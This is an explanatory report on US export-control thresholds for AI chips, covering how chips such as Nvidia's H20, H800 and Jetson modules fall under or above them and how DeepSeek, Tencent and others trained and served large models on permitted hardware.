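# AI chips below export-control thresholds: their use for fine-tuning, inference, robotics and the military

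## What the chip thresholds measure and which chips pass under them

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the chips used to build and run large artificial-intelligence (AI) systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, identifies the restricted chips mainly by numerical limits on performance. Exporters need a licence to ship a chip at or above the limits to China or several dozen other countries, but usually not for a chip below them. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, has designed several products to fall just under the limits. It also sells many slower chips, including some for robots, that are well below the limits.

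Chips below the thresholds can run and fine-tune capable AI models, control robots and guide drones. In large enough numbers, they can also train large models from scratch, though their low speed makes the largest training runs slow and expensive. A performance limit can therefore hold back the training of the most advanced models, but restricting most other uses, including military ones, requires rules about who buys a chip and for what purpose.

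### Limits on chips and limits on training runs

Export-control thresholds are easy to confuse with training-compute thresholds, which also appear in AI policy. An export-control threshold applies to the number of operations a chip can perform per second, while a training-compute threshold applies to the total number of operations used to train a model, whatever chips performed them. The training-compute threshold cited most often is 10^26 operations.

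In its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) widened its chip controls and added a separate control on model weights (the trained parameters). The new control covered certain advanced models that were trained with at least 10^26 operations and whose developers keep the weights private. BIS never enforced the rule, and in November 2026 it formally withdrew most of the rule, including the entry for model weights, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

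Limiting the performance of each chip makes a training run of 10^26 operations more expensive but doesn't cap the run's size. Nvidia's H100, a leading data-centre chip of 2022, is rated at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, which is fairly typical for a large training run, 10,000 H100s need a little under ten months to perform 10^26 operations. The H20, which Nvidia built to stay under the export limits, is rated at 148 trillion operations a second, so 10,000 H20s would need more than five years at the same percentage. But about 67,000 H20s would finish in the same ten months, if the developer could buy, power and connect them.

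### What training, fine-tuning and inference require

Four properties of a chip matter for AI work: its speed, the size of its memory, the rate at which it reads that memory (memory bandwidth), and the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips (interconnect bandwidth). How much each one matters depends on the kind of work.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text or other data. A common rule of thumb is that it takes six operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. A fairly small model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, takes about 7 × 10^23 operations. One server with eight H20s, again at 40% of rated speed, would need 48 years. Developers instead divide the work among hundreds or thousands of chips, which must combine their results at every step, so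 slow links between them leave them idle. Training also requires a lot of memory, usually around 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes (GB) for this model, because the chip stores corrections and running averages along with each parameter.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data for a particular use. It takes the same number of operations per token as pretraining but uses far fewer tokens. The server that would need 48 years for pretraining can fine-tune on 100 million tokens in under three hours. The job also fits on a single machine, so the links between machines don't matter.

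Inference means running a trained model to obtain its outputs, and for a language model it has two phases. The chip first processes the whole prompt at once, and how long this takes depends on its computing speed. It then generates the answer one token at a time, reading the model's parameters from memory again for each token. At two bytes per parameter, the small model occupies 16 GB. An H20 reads 4.0 terabytes (TB) a second, so it can read those parameters at most 250 times a second. The H100 reads 3.35 TB a second, which allows about 210. For a single user, the restricted H100 is therefore slightly slower than the H20 at generating tokens. When an operator serves many users at once, each reading of the parameters is shared among them, so computing speed matters more as the number of users grows.

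### The test of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set the first chip limits. It covered a chip only if the chip met both a speed threshold and a data-transfer threshold. The chip's processing speed, in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation, had to be at least 4,800. The chip also had to be able to exchange at least 600 GB a second with chips other than memory, counting all its connections in both directions.

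Multiplying speed by bit length gives a chip roughly the same score at different precisions. A chip that handles 16-bit numbers at one speed typically handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, so 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both score 4,800. BIS told exporters to use the speed for dense calculations. Nvidia's brochures often give a figure twice as high, which applies only when half of the numbers are zero in a pattern that lets the chip skip them.

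Nvidia's A100, the company's main AI chip of 2020, scored 4,992 and had links of 600 GB a second, so it narrowly met both conditions for needing a licence. Nvidia soon had replacements for China, the A800 and the H800. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes them as basically the same chips as the A100 and the H100, with slower links and, in the H800, weaker 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI. Nvidia cut the H800's links from 900 to 400 GB a second but left its 16-bit speed unchanged. The H800 still scored about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but was legal to sell without a licence because a chip needed one only if it met both conditions.

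It made sense for BIS to include the links, because they matter most for pretraining across many chips, which was the use that worried the agency. But the condition let chip designers avoid the controls easily, by slowing the links and leaving the rest of the chip unchanged.

### The test of October 2023

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that some chips outside its limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the interconnect condition with a measure of a chip's speed relative to its area.

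The measure of speed stayed nearly the same but gained a name, total processing performance (TPP), and a stricter definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform at its theoretical peak. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The industry counts each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a factor of two. TPP therefore equals the dense speed on the manufacturer's data sheet times the bit length. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

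Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Only dies with non-planar transistors count, which in practice means those made on processes of about 16 nanometres or below. Separate memory stacks in the same package do not count.

With these two measures BIS drew two tiers:

- **Upper tier (3A090.a):** TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more.
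- **Lower tier (3A090.b):** TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the US list of items under export control, covers these chips. The 2023 rule presumed that BIS would refuse a licence to export an upper-tier chip to China. For a lower-tier chip, the exporter could use a lighter procedure and notify BIS 25 days before shipping.

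The rule tests density as well as speed because, with a speed test alone, a manufacturer could sell several small chips that together did the work of one forbidden chip. If an H100 were cut into four equal parts, each would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the 4,800 threshold. But each part would have the same density as the whole, because speed and area shrink together, and at over 19 it is far above the 5.92 threshold. A manufacturer would have to cut the H100 into ten parts before each fell below a TPP of 1,600, under which density no longer counts. It also could not mount the ten parts on one circuit board, because BIS counts the chips on a board together, as CSET (the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University) pointed out in its guide to the rule.

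According to CSET, BIS did not simply lower the TPP limit to 1,600 because that would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips, neither of which the government wanted to control. Density separates old designs from new ones. Nvidia's V100 of 2017, for instance, has a TPP of 2,000 but needs a die of 815 square millimetres to reach it, so its density is only about 2.5 and it falls outside both tiers.

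The thresholds have not changed since. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* reprinted the whole entry in February 2025 with the same limits. The bureau's November 2026 rule adds new licence requirements for the chips the entry describes.

### The H100 and the H20 under the formula

The H100's dense speed at 16 bits is about 989 trillion operations a second. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the upper limit. Nvidia gives the die area as 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4.

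For the H20, the same calculation gives 148 × 16 = 2,368. Nvidia uses the same large die but disables much of its computing circuitry. BIS counts the die's whole area, including the disabled parts, so the density falls along with the speed, to about 2.9 (2,368 ÷ 814).

Those two results place the H20 just outside both tiers. Its TPP is 32 points, or 1.3%, below 2,400, the level at which a density of 1.6 would have been enough to make it a controlled chip. Between 1,600 and 2,400 the density limit is 3.2, and the H20's density is about 9% below that. Any die area above 740 square millimetres would keep it under the limit. The figures strongly suggest that the chip was designed to fit the rule.

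Nvidia could hardly have exceeded a TPP of 2,400 with a single die and still passed under the thresholds. A chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 passes only if its density is below 1.6, which takes more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, and standard lithography machines cannot print a die larger than about 858. A manufacturer can join several dies in one package, but going from just under 2,400 to just under 4,800 would take four times the silicon for twice the speed. In practice, 2,400 is the limit for a data-centre chip that ships to China without a licence under this entry.

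That ceiling is low by current standards. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's B300, the fastest chip in their data, which runs to 2025, has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20. Although the H20 passes under the thresholds, the US government stopped its export to China in April 2025. It allowed exports again three months later, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

### Chips for uses outside the data centre

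Everything so far concerns data-centre chips. A note to the entry excludes most other chips. A chip "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" is subject only to a TPP limit of 4,800, regardless of its density. Above that limit, the 2023 rule still treated such a chip less strictly than a data-centre chip of the same speed, requiring the 25-day notification for China instead of a full licence.

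BIS wanted to avoid controlling more and more consumer products as gaming chips got faster each year. A fixed density limit would eventually have caught nearly all of them. According to CSET, officials and lawyers decide whether a chip qualifies under the clause by considering whether the designer gave it features specific to data centres, such as a high-bandwidth connection socket, and whether the designer advertises it for them. Classification therefore depends on the seller's design and marketing, and a buyer who puts gaming cards into a server does not change it, although other rules may still apply to that buyer.

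Nvidia's gaming cards show how much performance the clause allows. The RTX 4090, its fastest gaming card of 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300, and under the 2023 rule its export to China required notification. Nvidia then made the RTX 4090 D for the Chinese market, with about a tenth fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,700, twice that of the H20. The RTX 4090 D has a density of 7.7 on a die of about 609 square millimetres, which would put it in the upper tier if Nvidia sold it for data centres.

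The clause matters as much for robots. Nvidia's Jetson products are edge modules, small computers that run AI models on board a machine. The Jetson Orin NX has a TPP of roughly 400, or about 630 in a faster mode that Nvidia added later, and would be permitted under any version of the test. The newer Jetson Thor, which Nvidia sells for humanoid robots, reaches about 4,140. Its density is at least 4.8, the figure for the largest die that can be printed, so it would fall in at least the lower tier if it were a data-centre chip. It is permitted only because Nvidia designed it for robots and markets it for them.

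### Seven chips compared

The table lists the chips that matter most for judging the thresholds. The speeds, memory sizes and bandwidths come from Nvidia's published specifications, and the TPP figures are calculated by applying the formula to dense speeds.

| Chip | Main use | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Data centre | 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | Above the limits of both 2022 and 2023 |
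| H800 | Data centre, for China | 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | Permitted in 2022 because of its slower links; above the 2023 limits |
| H20 | Data centre, for China | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | Just below the 2023 limits; BIS required a licence separately from April 2025 |
| H200 | Data centre | 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | Above the limits; case-by-case licences for China since January 2026 |
| RTX 4090 D | Gaming, for China | 4,700 | 24 GB | 1.0 TB/s | Below the 4,800 limit for chips outside data centres |
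| Jetson Orin NX (16 GB) | Robots and drones | 400–630 | 16 GB | 0.1 TB/s | Far below every limit |
| Jetson Thor (T5000) | Robots | 4,140 | 128 GB | 0.27 TB/s | Below the 4,800 limit for chips outside data centres |

As of December 2026, these thresholds still determine which chips need a licence, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) now reviews sales of H200-class chips to China case by case. It has also extended licensing to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

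The chips rank differently by memory than by TPP. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's speed, yet it has more memory and reads it faster. The RTX 4090 D has twice the H20's rated speed but a quarter of its memory. Neither threshold counts memory size or bandwidth, and Del Sozzo and colleagues object to this because both are particularly important in AI, the field the controls target. Their data suggest that the omission is becoming more serious. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled about every 1.4 years, but memory size and bandwidth have doubled only about every 3.3 years, so memory increasingly limits how fast a chip works.

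BIS does control fast memory when it is sold on its own, for example to a Chinese company that wants to build its own AI processors. A third part of the entry, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor) if it delivers more than 2 GB a second per square millimetre. Once Nvidia has packaged the same memory in an H20, only the processor's TPP and performance density count.

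Chips below the thresholds still face some controls. Since 2022 BIS has listed chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations a second under a lighter entry, 3A991.p, which requires a licence for a handful of countries such as Iran and North Korea. Even the Jetson Orin NX exceeds that figure several times over. Sanctions on Russia, the rules on military end users, and the Entity List (a US register of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence) can all apply to a chip whatever its TPP. These restrictions depend on the destination and the buyer, so their effectiveness depends on how well the exporter knows where the chip will end up.

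## Training large models on permitted chips: DeepSeek and Tencent

When BIS wrote the thresholds, it worried most about the pretraining of large models. Chinese companies have nevertheless pretrained large models on chips that Nvidia sold them legally. The AI company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on about two thousand H800s, and the model matched leading American models of 2024 on many tests. The internet company Tencent may have trained a model of similar scale on the much slower H20, though the public evidence for that is thin.

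### Seven months of H800 sales

Nvidia announced the H800 in March 2023, five months after the first thresholds took effect. Fortune (2023) reported that its slower links kept it below the 2022 limit of 600 GB a second. The links between the eight chips in a server carried 400 GB a second, and the link to the host computer added about 128, bringing the total to roughly 528.

Slower links lengthen training, Nellis and Lee of Reuters noted in their report on the H800. But Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using the chip when news of it broke, according to Tom's Hardware.

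Nvidia sold the H800 in China for about seven months. On 23 October 2023, the US government told the company to stop shipping the chip immediately, according to a 2025 analysis of chip exports by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The order did not affect chips already in China. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, fourteen months after the last legal sale.

### How DeepSeek trained V3

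DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its layers contain many small networks, called "experts", and the model sends each token to a few of them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s. This took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days.

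At six operations per active parameter per token, the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the company's engineers, gives a somewhat higher figure of 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10^24 in all. Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, the higher figure comes to 386 trillion operations a second per chip. This closely matches the 385 trillion the engineers measured, which is 39% of the H800's 16-bit peak.

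DeepSeek estimated that the whole training, including the short stages after pretraining, cost $5.6 million. It multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour and left out earlier research and trial runs. Buying the 2,048 chips would take far more money upfront, about $61 million at around $30,000 each, a typical price for a chip of the H100's class.

The slow links were a serious problem for this kind of model, because each token has to travel to whichever chips hold its experts. Without countermeasures, communication between servers would have taken about as long as the calculations themselves. DeepSeek's engineers dealt with this in several ways:

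- **Overlapping the two kinds of work.** They wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, under which a chip calculates on one batch of tokens while it exchanges data for another. The method hides most of the communication time, but each part of the model has to be stored twice.
- **Limiting how far a token travels.** Each token goes to eight specialised experts per layer, which could sit on eight different servers. The engineers restricted every token to four servers. A token crosses the network between servers once for each of them, at about 40 GB a second, and then moves between the chips inside the server at about 160 GB a second.
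- **Reserving part of each chip for communication.** They gave 20 of the H800's 132 processing units the job of moving data, so about 15% of the chip did no training calculations.
- **Avoiding the most demanding way to divide a model.** Developers often split single matrix multiplications among several chips, which then have to exchange results constantly. DeepSeek saved enough memory elsewhere to do without this during training.
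- **Using 8-bit numbers.** Most of the multiplications ran at 8 bits instead of 16, which in theory doubles their speed. Sending tokens to their experts in 8-bit form also halved that part of the traffic. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

These measures recovered most of the performance lost to the slower links. Meta reported using 38% to 43% of its chips' peak when it trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model of 2024, on up to 16,384 H100s with full-speed links. DeepSeek's 39% is in the same range. The comparison slightly favors DeepSeek, because its percentage is measured against the 16-bit peak, although much of its arithmetic ran at 8 bits. Even so, the interconnect condition of 2022 did not keep the H800 from being a good training chip, which supports BIS's decision to drop the condition a year later.

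The controls seem to have limited DeepSeek more through the number of chips it could get. Zhao and colleagues designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips, but they write that the company deployed just over two thousand because of "policy and regulatory constraints". In an interview that IFP quotes, DeepSeek's chief executive likewise said that the company was short of advanced chips, not money. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, more than ten times as many as DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek made up for much of that difference with a more efficient model, which needs about a tenth as many operations per token as Llama.

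### The evidence on Tencent's Hunyuan-Large

The H800 computed quickly but had slow links to other chips, so DeepSeek's success with it does not show that a slow chip can do the same work. The much slower H20, which the 2023 thresholds still allowed, would be a better test.

Tencent released Hunyuan-Large on 5 November 2024. The model has 389 billion parameters, uses 52 billion of them per token, and outscored Llama 3.1 405B on several tests. IFP argues that Tencent probably trained it on H20s, citing an independent analysis of the training procedure and a page of Tencent's instructions that mentions the chip.

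The instructions are weak evidence that Tencent pretrained the model on H20s. A copy on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, shows that Tencent tested its training scripts on H20s, but those scripts are for fine-tuning a finished model, as IFP acknowledges. Fine-tuning all the model's parameters takes at least 32 H20s. According to the deployment section, running the model at 16 bits takes 16 "H800 or H20 GPUs", so Tencent evidently had both kinds. It could have pretrained the model on H800s and used the H20s only afterwards.

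### The supercomputer rule

IFP is interested in Tencent's cluster because of an end-use control, a rule that depends on what a chip is used for. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. The volume is about 1,180 cubic metres, equivalent to a 6,400-square-foot room with a low ceiling.

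BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a licence to ship even a chip below the performance thresholds if the exporter knows, or is aware of a high probability, that the chip will go into a supercomputer in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS's default is to refuse such a licence, with exceptions mainly for companies based in the United States or allied countries. BIS can also tell a particular company that certain sales need a licence because the risk of such a use is too high. According to an editor's note IFP added to its analysis, the US government used the supercomputer restrictions in this way against the H20 in April 2025.

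Nvidia lists a 32-bit speed of 74 trillion operations a second for the H20, so about 2,700 of them reach 200 petaflops. IFP estimates that they would fill 85 racks and take up some 15,300 cubic feet, including the aisles. An ordinary data centre would therefore easily exceed the limit. But the definition limits computing power within a given space, so an operator could apparently avoid it by spreading the same racks over nearly three times the usual volume. This would need longer cables and a larger building.

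The figure of 2,700 depends on which 32-bit speed counts. The H20 reaches 74 trillion operations per second only in TF32, an Nvidia format that stores numbers in 32 bits but rounds them to fewer for multiplication. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic it reaches 44 trillion, which would raise the limit to about 4,500 chips. The choice of speed determines whether DeepSeek's cluster, which IFP also considers a likely breach, exceeds the limit. Its 2,048 H800s reach about 1,000 petaflops in TF32, five times the limit, but only about 137 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which is below it. The definition does not mention TF32.

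### Could Tencent have stayed under the limit?

IFP uses the limit of 2,700 chips to argue that Tencent probably exceeded it. It takes the training of Hunyuan-Large to have required 3.5 × 10^24 operations. At 40% of the H20's rated 16-bit speed, the calculation is:

3.5 × 10^24 ÷ (2,700 × 148 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 2.2 × 10^7 seconds, or about 253 days

At 90% of rated speed, the same run would take 113 days, which is the basis of IFP's range of four to nine months. The upper end is much more realistic, since even DeepSeek's heavily optimised run reached only 39% of rated speed. A footnote in the analysis instead gives a range of 67 to 151 days, which matches a cluster of 4,500 chips, the limit under the slower 32-bit speed.

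The number of operations is also uncertain. Tencent trained the model on about 7 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives 2.2 × 10^24. The higher figure apparently comes from Tencent's own formula, which uses about 9.6 operations instead of six. At the lower figure, 2,700 H20s running at 40% of their rated speed would take a little over five months to train the model.

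Nvidia's distributors began taking orders for the H20 in early 2024, and Tencent released Hunyuan-Large that November. An eight-month training run would hardly have fit into that time, but a five-month run could have. If Tencent did pretrain the model on H20s, it may well have used more than 2,700 of them, as IFP concludes, but the published facts do not establish either point.

### The cost of pooling slow chips

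A developer with enough H20s can train a model of this size, regardless of what Tencent did. In 16-bit speed, one H100 or H800 equals about 6.7 H20s. If the H20s ran at the same percentage of their peak speed as DeepSeek's H800s, repeating DeepSeek-V3's pretraining in 54 days would take about 13,700 of them. With only 2,048 H20s, the run would take about a year.

Power use rises less than the number of chips, because each H20 draws less. Nvidia specifies up to 400 watts for the H20 and 700 for the H100, so H20s need about 3.8 times the power to match the H100s' speed. For a run like DeepSeek's, the chips alone would draw about 5.5 megawatts instead of 1.4. The extra electricity over 54 days would cost perhaps half a million dollars, which is little compared with the price of the chips.

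The chips and network needed to train the same model in the same time would cost about three times as much with H20s as with H800s. IFP puts the price of an H20 at roughly $12,000, so 13,700 would cost about $164 million. Each chip also needs its own network connection. Zhao and colleagues estimate about $4,400 per connection in their own design, which works for up to 16,384 chips, and $7,500 in a conventional design for larger clusters. At the lower price, the network would cost $60 million for the H20s, compared with $9 million for DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s. Chips and network together would cost around $225 million for H20s and $70 million for H800s.

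Larger clusters also fail more often, since one broken chip or cable can stop the whole run. Zhao and colleagues note that the probability of such a failure grows in proportion to the system's size. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on its 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, 2,048 chips would have about one interruption a day, and 13,700 would have about one every four hours. Meta still kept its cluster training more than 90% of the time, so a capable engineering team can cope with failures at this rate.

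The H20's faster links make it easier to work with than the H800 in one respect. Nvidia left them at the full 900 GB a second because the 2023 rule no longer counted link speed. Relative to its computing speed, an H20 can exchange about 15 times as much data with the other chips in its server as an H800 can. A team with H20s mainly has to divide the training among many more chips, rather than work around slow links as DeepSeek's engineers did.

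### Training across sites and on weaker hardware

A developer could also keep every cluster below 2,700 H20s by dividing a training run among several sites. Ordinary training is hard to do over long distances because the chips combine their results at every step. One of two ways around this, open to rich companies, is to connect the sites with very fast private lines. Google did this when it trained Gemini 2.5, one of the leading models of 2025, across several data centres. It has not published the model's size or cost.

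A developer without such lines can let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before combining the changes, which reduces the traffic a hundredfold or more. The American company Prime Intellect used this method in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on H100s spread over three continents. In early 2026 a group of participants connected over the internet trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using roughly a seventh as many operations as DeepSeek-V3 required. These projects show that large models can be trained over slow connections between sites. INTELLECT-1, at least, doesn't show that they can be trained on slow chips, because it used H100s.

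Chinese companies have also trained large models on weaker hardware within a single cluster. In 2025 Huawei trained Pangu Ultra on 8,192 of its own Ascend chips, which are slower than the H100 and which US thresholds do not stop it from using in China. The model has 135 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. Training it took about three times as many operations as training DeepSeek-V3. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, reported the same year that it had trained a model of about 290 billion parameters without the best Nvidia chips. It put the cost of training on a trillion tokens at 5.1 million yuan (about $700,000) with lower-specification hardware, about 20% less than with high-performance chips.

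The table compares these runs with the training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The totals use six operations per active parameter per token, except for the higher figure for Hunyuan-Large.

| Model | Hardware | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Operations needed for 10^26, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | H100s on three continents | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 1,700 |
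| Covenant-72B (2026) | Machines connected over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 210 |
| Hunyuan-Large (2024) | Undisclosed, possibly H20s | 52 billion | 7 trillion | 2.2–3.5 × 10^24 | 29–46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800s | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 30 |
| Pangu Ultra (2025) | 8,192 Huawei Ascend chips | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9 |
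| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Up to 16,384 H100s | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 |

Chinese companies have ordered enough H20s to far exceed these totals. In early 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had placed orders worth $16 billion, which IFP converts to about 1.3 million chips. In 16-bit speed, these would equal about 200,000 H100s, as many chips as xAI had in Colossus, then the world's largest AI cluster. Just 5% of the order, or 67,000 H20s, could complete a run of 10^26 operations in ten months. But IFP reads the supercomputer rule as requiring the buyer to divide those 67,000 chips among 25 separate clusters.

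## Running models at scale: the Nvidia H20

The H20 is slow at training, but it generates text slightly faster than the H100 for a single user because it reads memory faster. When many users share a chip, the H100 generates several times as much text. Even so, Chinese companies run some of the largest open-weight models on H20s. When the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, it used bandwidth as the criterion.

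### Why memory limits generation

A chip rereads a model's parameters for every token it generates because the parameters take up many gigabytes and the storage on the chip itself holds only tens of megabytes. The chip also cannot normally produce several tokens in one pass, since each token depends on those before it.

A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte (8 bits), occupies 70 GB, which fits in the memory of either an H20 or an H100. The H20 reads 4,000 GB a second, so it can read all the parameters about 57 times a second (4,000 ÷ 70) and produce at most about 57 tokens a second. The H100 reads 3,350 GB a second, so its limit is about 48 tokens a second.

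That 19% difference is the basis for a widely repeated claim. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) wrote in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. IFP repeated the figure for the H20 in 2025, when it urged the government to stop the chip's export.

Arithmetic speed hardly matters in this example. The chip performs two operations, a multiplication and an addition, on each byte it reads. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) calculates that the H20 can perform about 74 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and the H100 about 590. With one user, the H20 therefore uses less than 3% of its arithmetic capacity, and the H100 about 0.3%. The H20 has about 85% less arithmetic capacity than the H100, but a single user would leave the H100's extra capacity idle.

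Processing a prompt is different because all its tokens are available at the start, so the chip can fetch each parameter once and apply it to every token. With 4,000 tokens, each byte fetched is used in 8,000 operations. That is far more than either chip can perform in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so arithmetic speed limits how fast the prompt is processed. At their rated 8-bit speeds, the H20 would need 1.9 seconds to process this prompt and the H100 less than 0.3.

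### How the comparison changes with many users

During generation, the chip can also serve many requests with one reading of the parameters. Each additional request adds almost no time until the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the H20 reaches that point at 37 requests and the H100 at nearly 300.

| Simultaneous requests | H20, tokens per second in total | H100, tokens per second in total |
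|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 |
| 10 | 570 | 480 |
| 45 | 2,110 | 2,150 |
| 100 | 2,110 | 4,790 |
| 300 | 2,110 | 14,100 |

The H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 requests. At 100 requests, each user receives 48 tokens a second on the H100 and 21 on the H20.

These figures assume that both chips reach their rated speeds and can read and calculate at the same time. They also leave out the stored context, which is the intermediate results the chip keeps for all earlier tokens in a request so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. The chip reads these results each time it produces a new token. In Llama 3 70B, Meta's model of this size, they take up about 0.16 megabytes per token in 8-bit form, so a request with 8,000 tokens of context adds 1.3 GB to the data the chip has to hold and read.

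Stored context helps the H20 because it adds more memory reads than arithmetic. With 4,000 tokens of context per request, the H100 overtakes the H20 at nearly 70 requests instead of 45. With 8,000 tokens, it does so at roughly 140. A single chip of either type could not hold that many long requests, so an operator would have to spread the model over an eight-chip server.

Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek's, also suit the H20. Each token uses only a few experts, but a group of requests soon uses nearly all of them. Liu calculates that 64 requests would use about 87% of the experts in a model of DeepSeek-V3's design. The chips then have to read almost the whole model but do little arithmetic with each part. On 16 H20s with about 8,000 tokens of context per request, arithmetic would start to take longer than reading the parameters only at around 225 requests.

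In the simplest arrangement, the 16 chips would run out of memory well before that, at about 70 requests, because each chip stores the context of every request. Dividing the requests among the chips raises the limit to about 644.

### Measured speeds on H20 servers

Engineers at Ant Group, which runs H20s in very large numbers, measured their speed on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, the same number as V3. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with prompts of 4,096 tokens, a server of eight H20s reads 16,500 input tokens a second or generates 5,700 output tokens a second. The engineers used separate servers for the two tasks.

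Two reports on faster chips allow a rough comparison with the H20. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives figures for DeepSeek's own service, which runs V3 and R1 on H800s. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test on 96 H100s with shorter prompts of 2,000 tokens.

| Chip | Operator | Input tokens per second, per chip | Output tokens per second, per chip |
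|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Ant Group | 2,060 | 710 |
| H800 | DeepSeek | 4,030 | 1,850 |
| H100 | LMSYS | 6,540 | 2,790 |

When generating output tokens, the H20 reached 38% of the H800's rate and 26% of the H100's. These percentages are approximate because the prompts and required response times differed, but they rule out a 20% advantage for the H20 in a busy service. Both are well above 15%, the ratio of the H20's arithmetic speed to that of the other chips. At the prices used above, $12,000 and $30,000, an H20 costs about 40% as much as an H100-class chip. Per dollar spent on chips, the H20 therefore generates between 64% and 96% as many output tokens as an H100-class chip.

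Ant Group's service levels show where computing power starts to limit the H20's output. When each user had to receive a token at least every 50 milliseconds, each chip handled 32 requests and produced 675 tokens a second. Relaxing the limit to 70 milliseconds allowed 48 requests per chip but raised each chip's total output only 6%, to 714 tokens a second. Ant Group's fastest service, with a token at least every 30 milliseconds, allowed only 12 requests per chip, and output fell to 423 tokens a second.

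A light load leaves arithmetic capacity unused, and engineers can use it for speculative decoding, in which a small, fast component guesses several tokens ahead. The large model checks the guesses together, so reading the parameters once can yield several tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that guessing further ahead made a single request 21% faster but reduced output by 18% at 32 requests per chip, where the checking competed with other work.

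By August 2026, Ant Group's engineers were running a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports that one server using a 141 GB version of the H20 generated up to 271 tokens a second for a single user. Nvidia's B300 reached 384 tokens a second, 1.42 times as many, despite having about 46 times the peak arithmetic speed at the precisions used. The B300's memory bandwidth, which matters more for a single user, is 1.67 times the H20's.

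The setup that reached 271 tokens a second had little room for other requests. For everyday use, the engineers recommend spreading the model over two servers, which gave a single user 150 to 174 tokens a second, or about 38 without speculative decoding. With 16 requests per chip, each server produced 4,670 tokens a second, and each user received a token about every 27 milliseconds.

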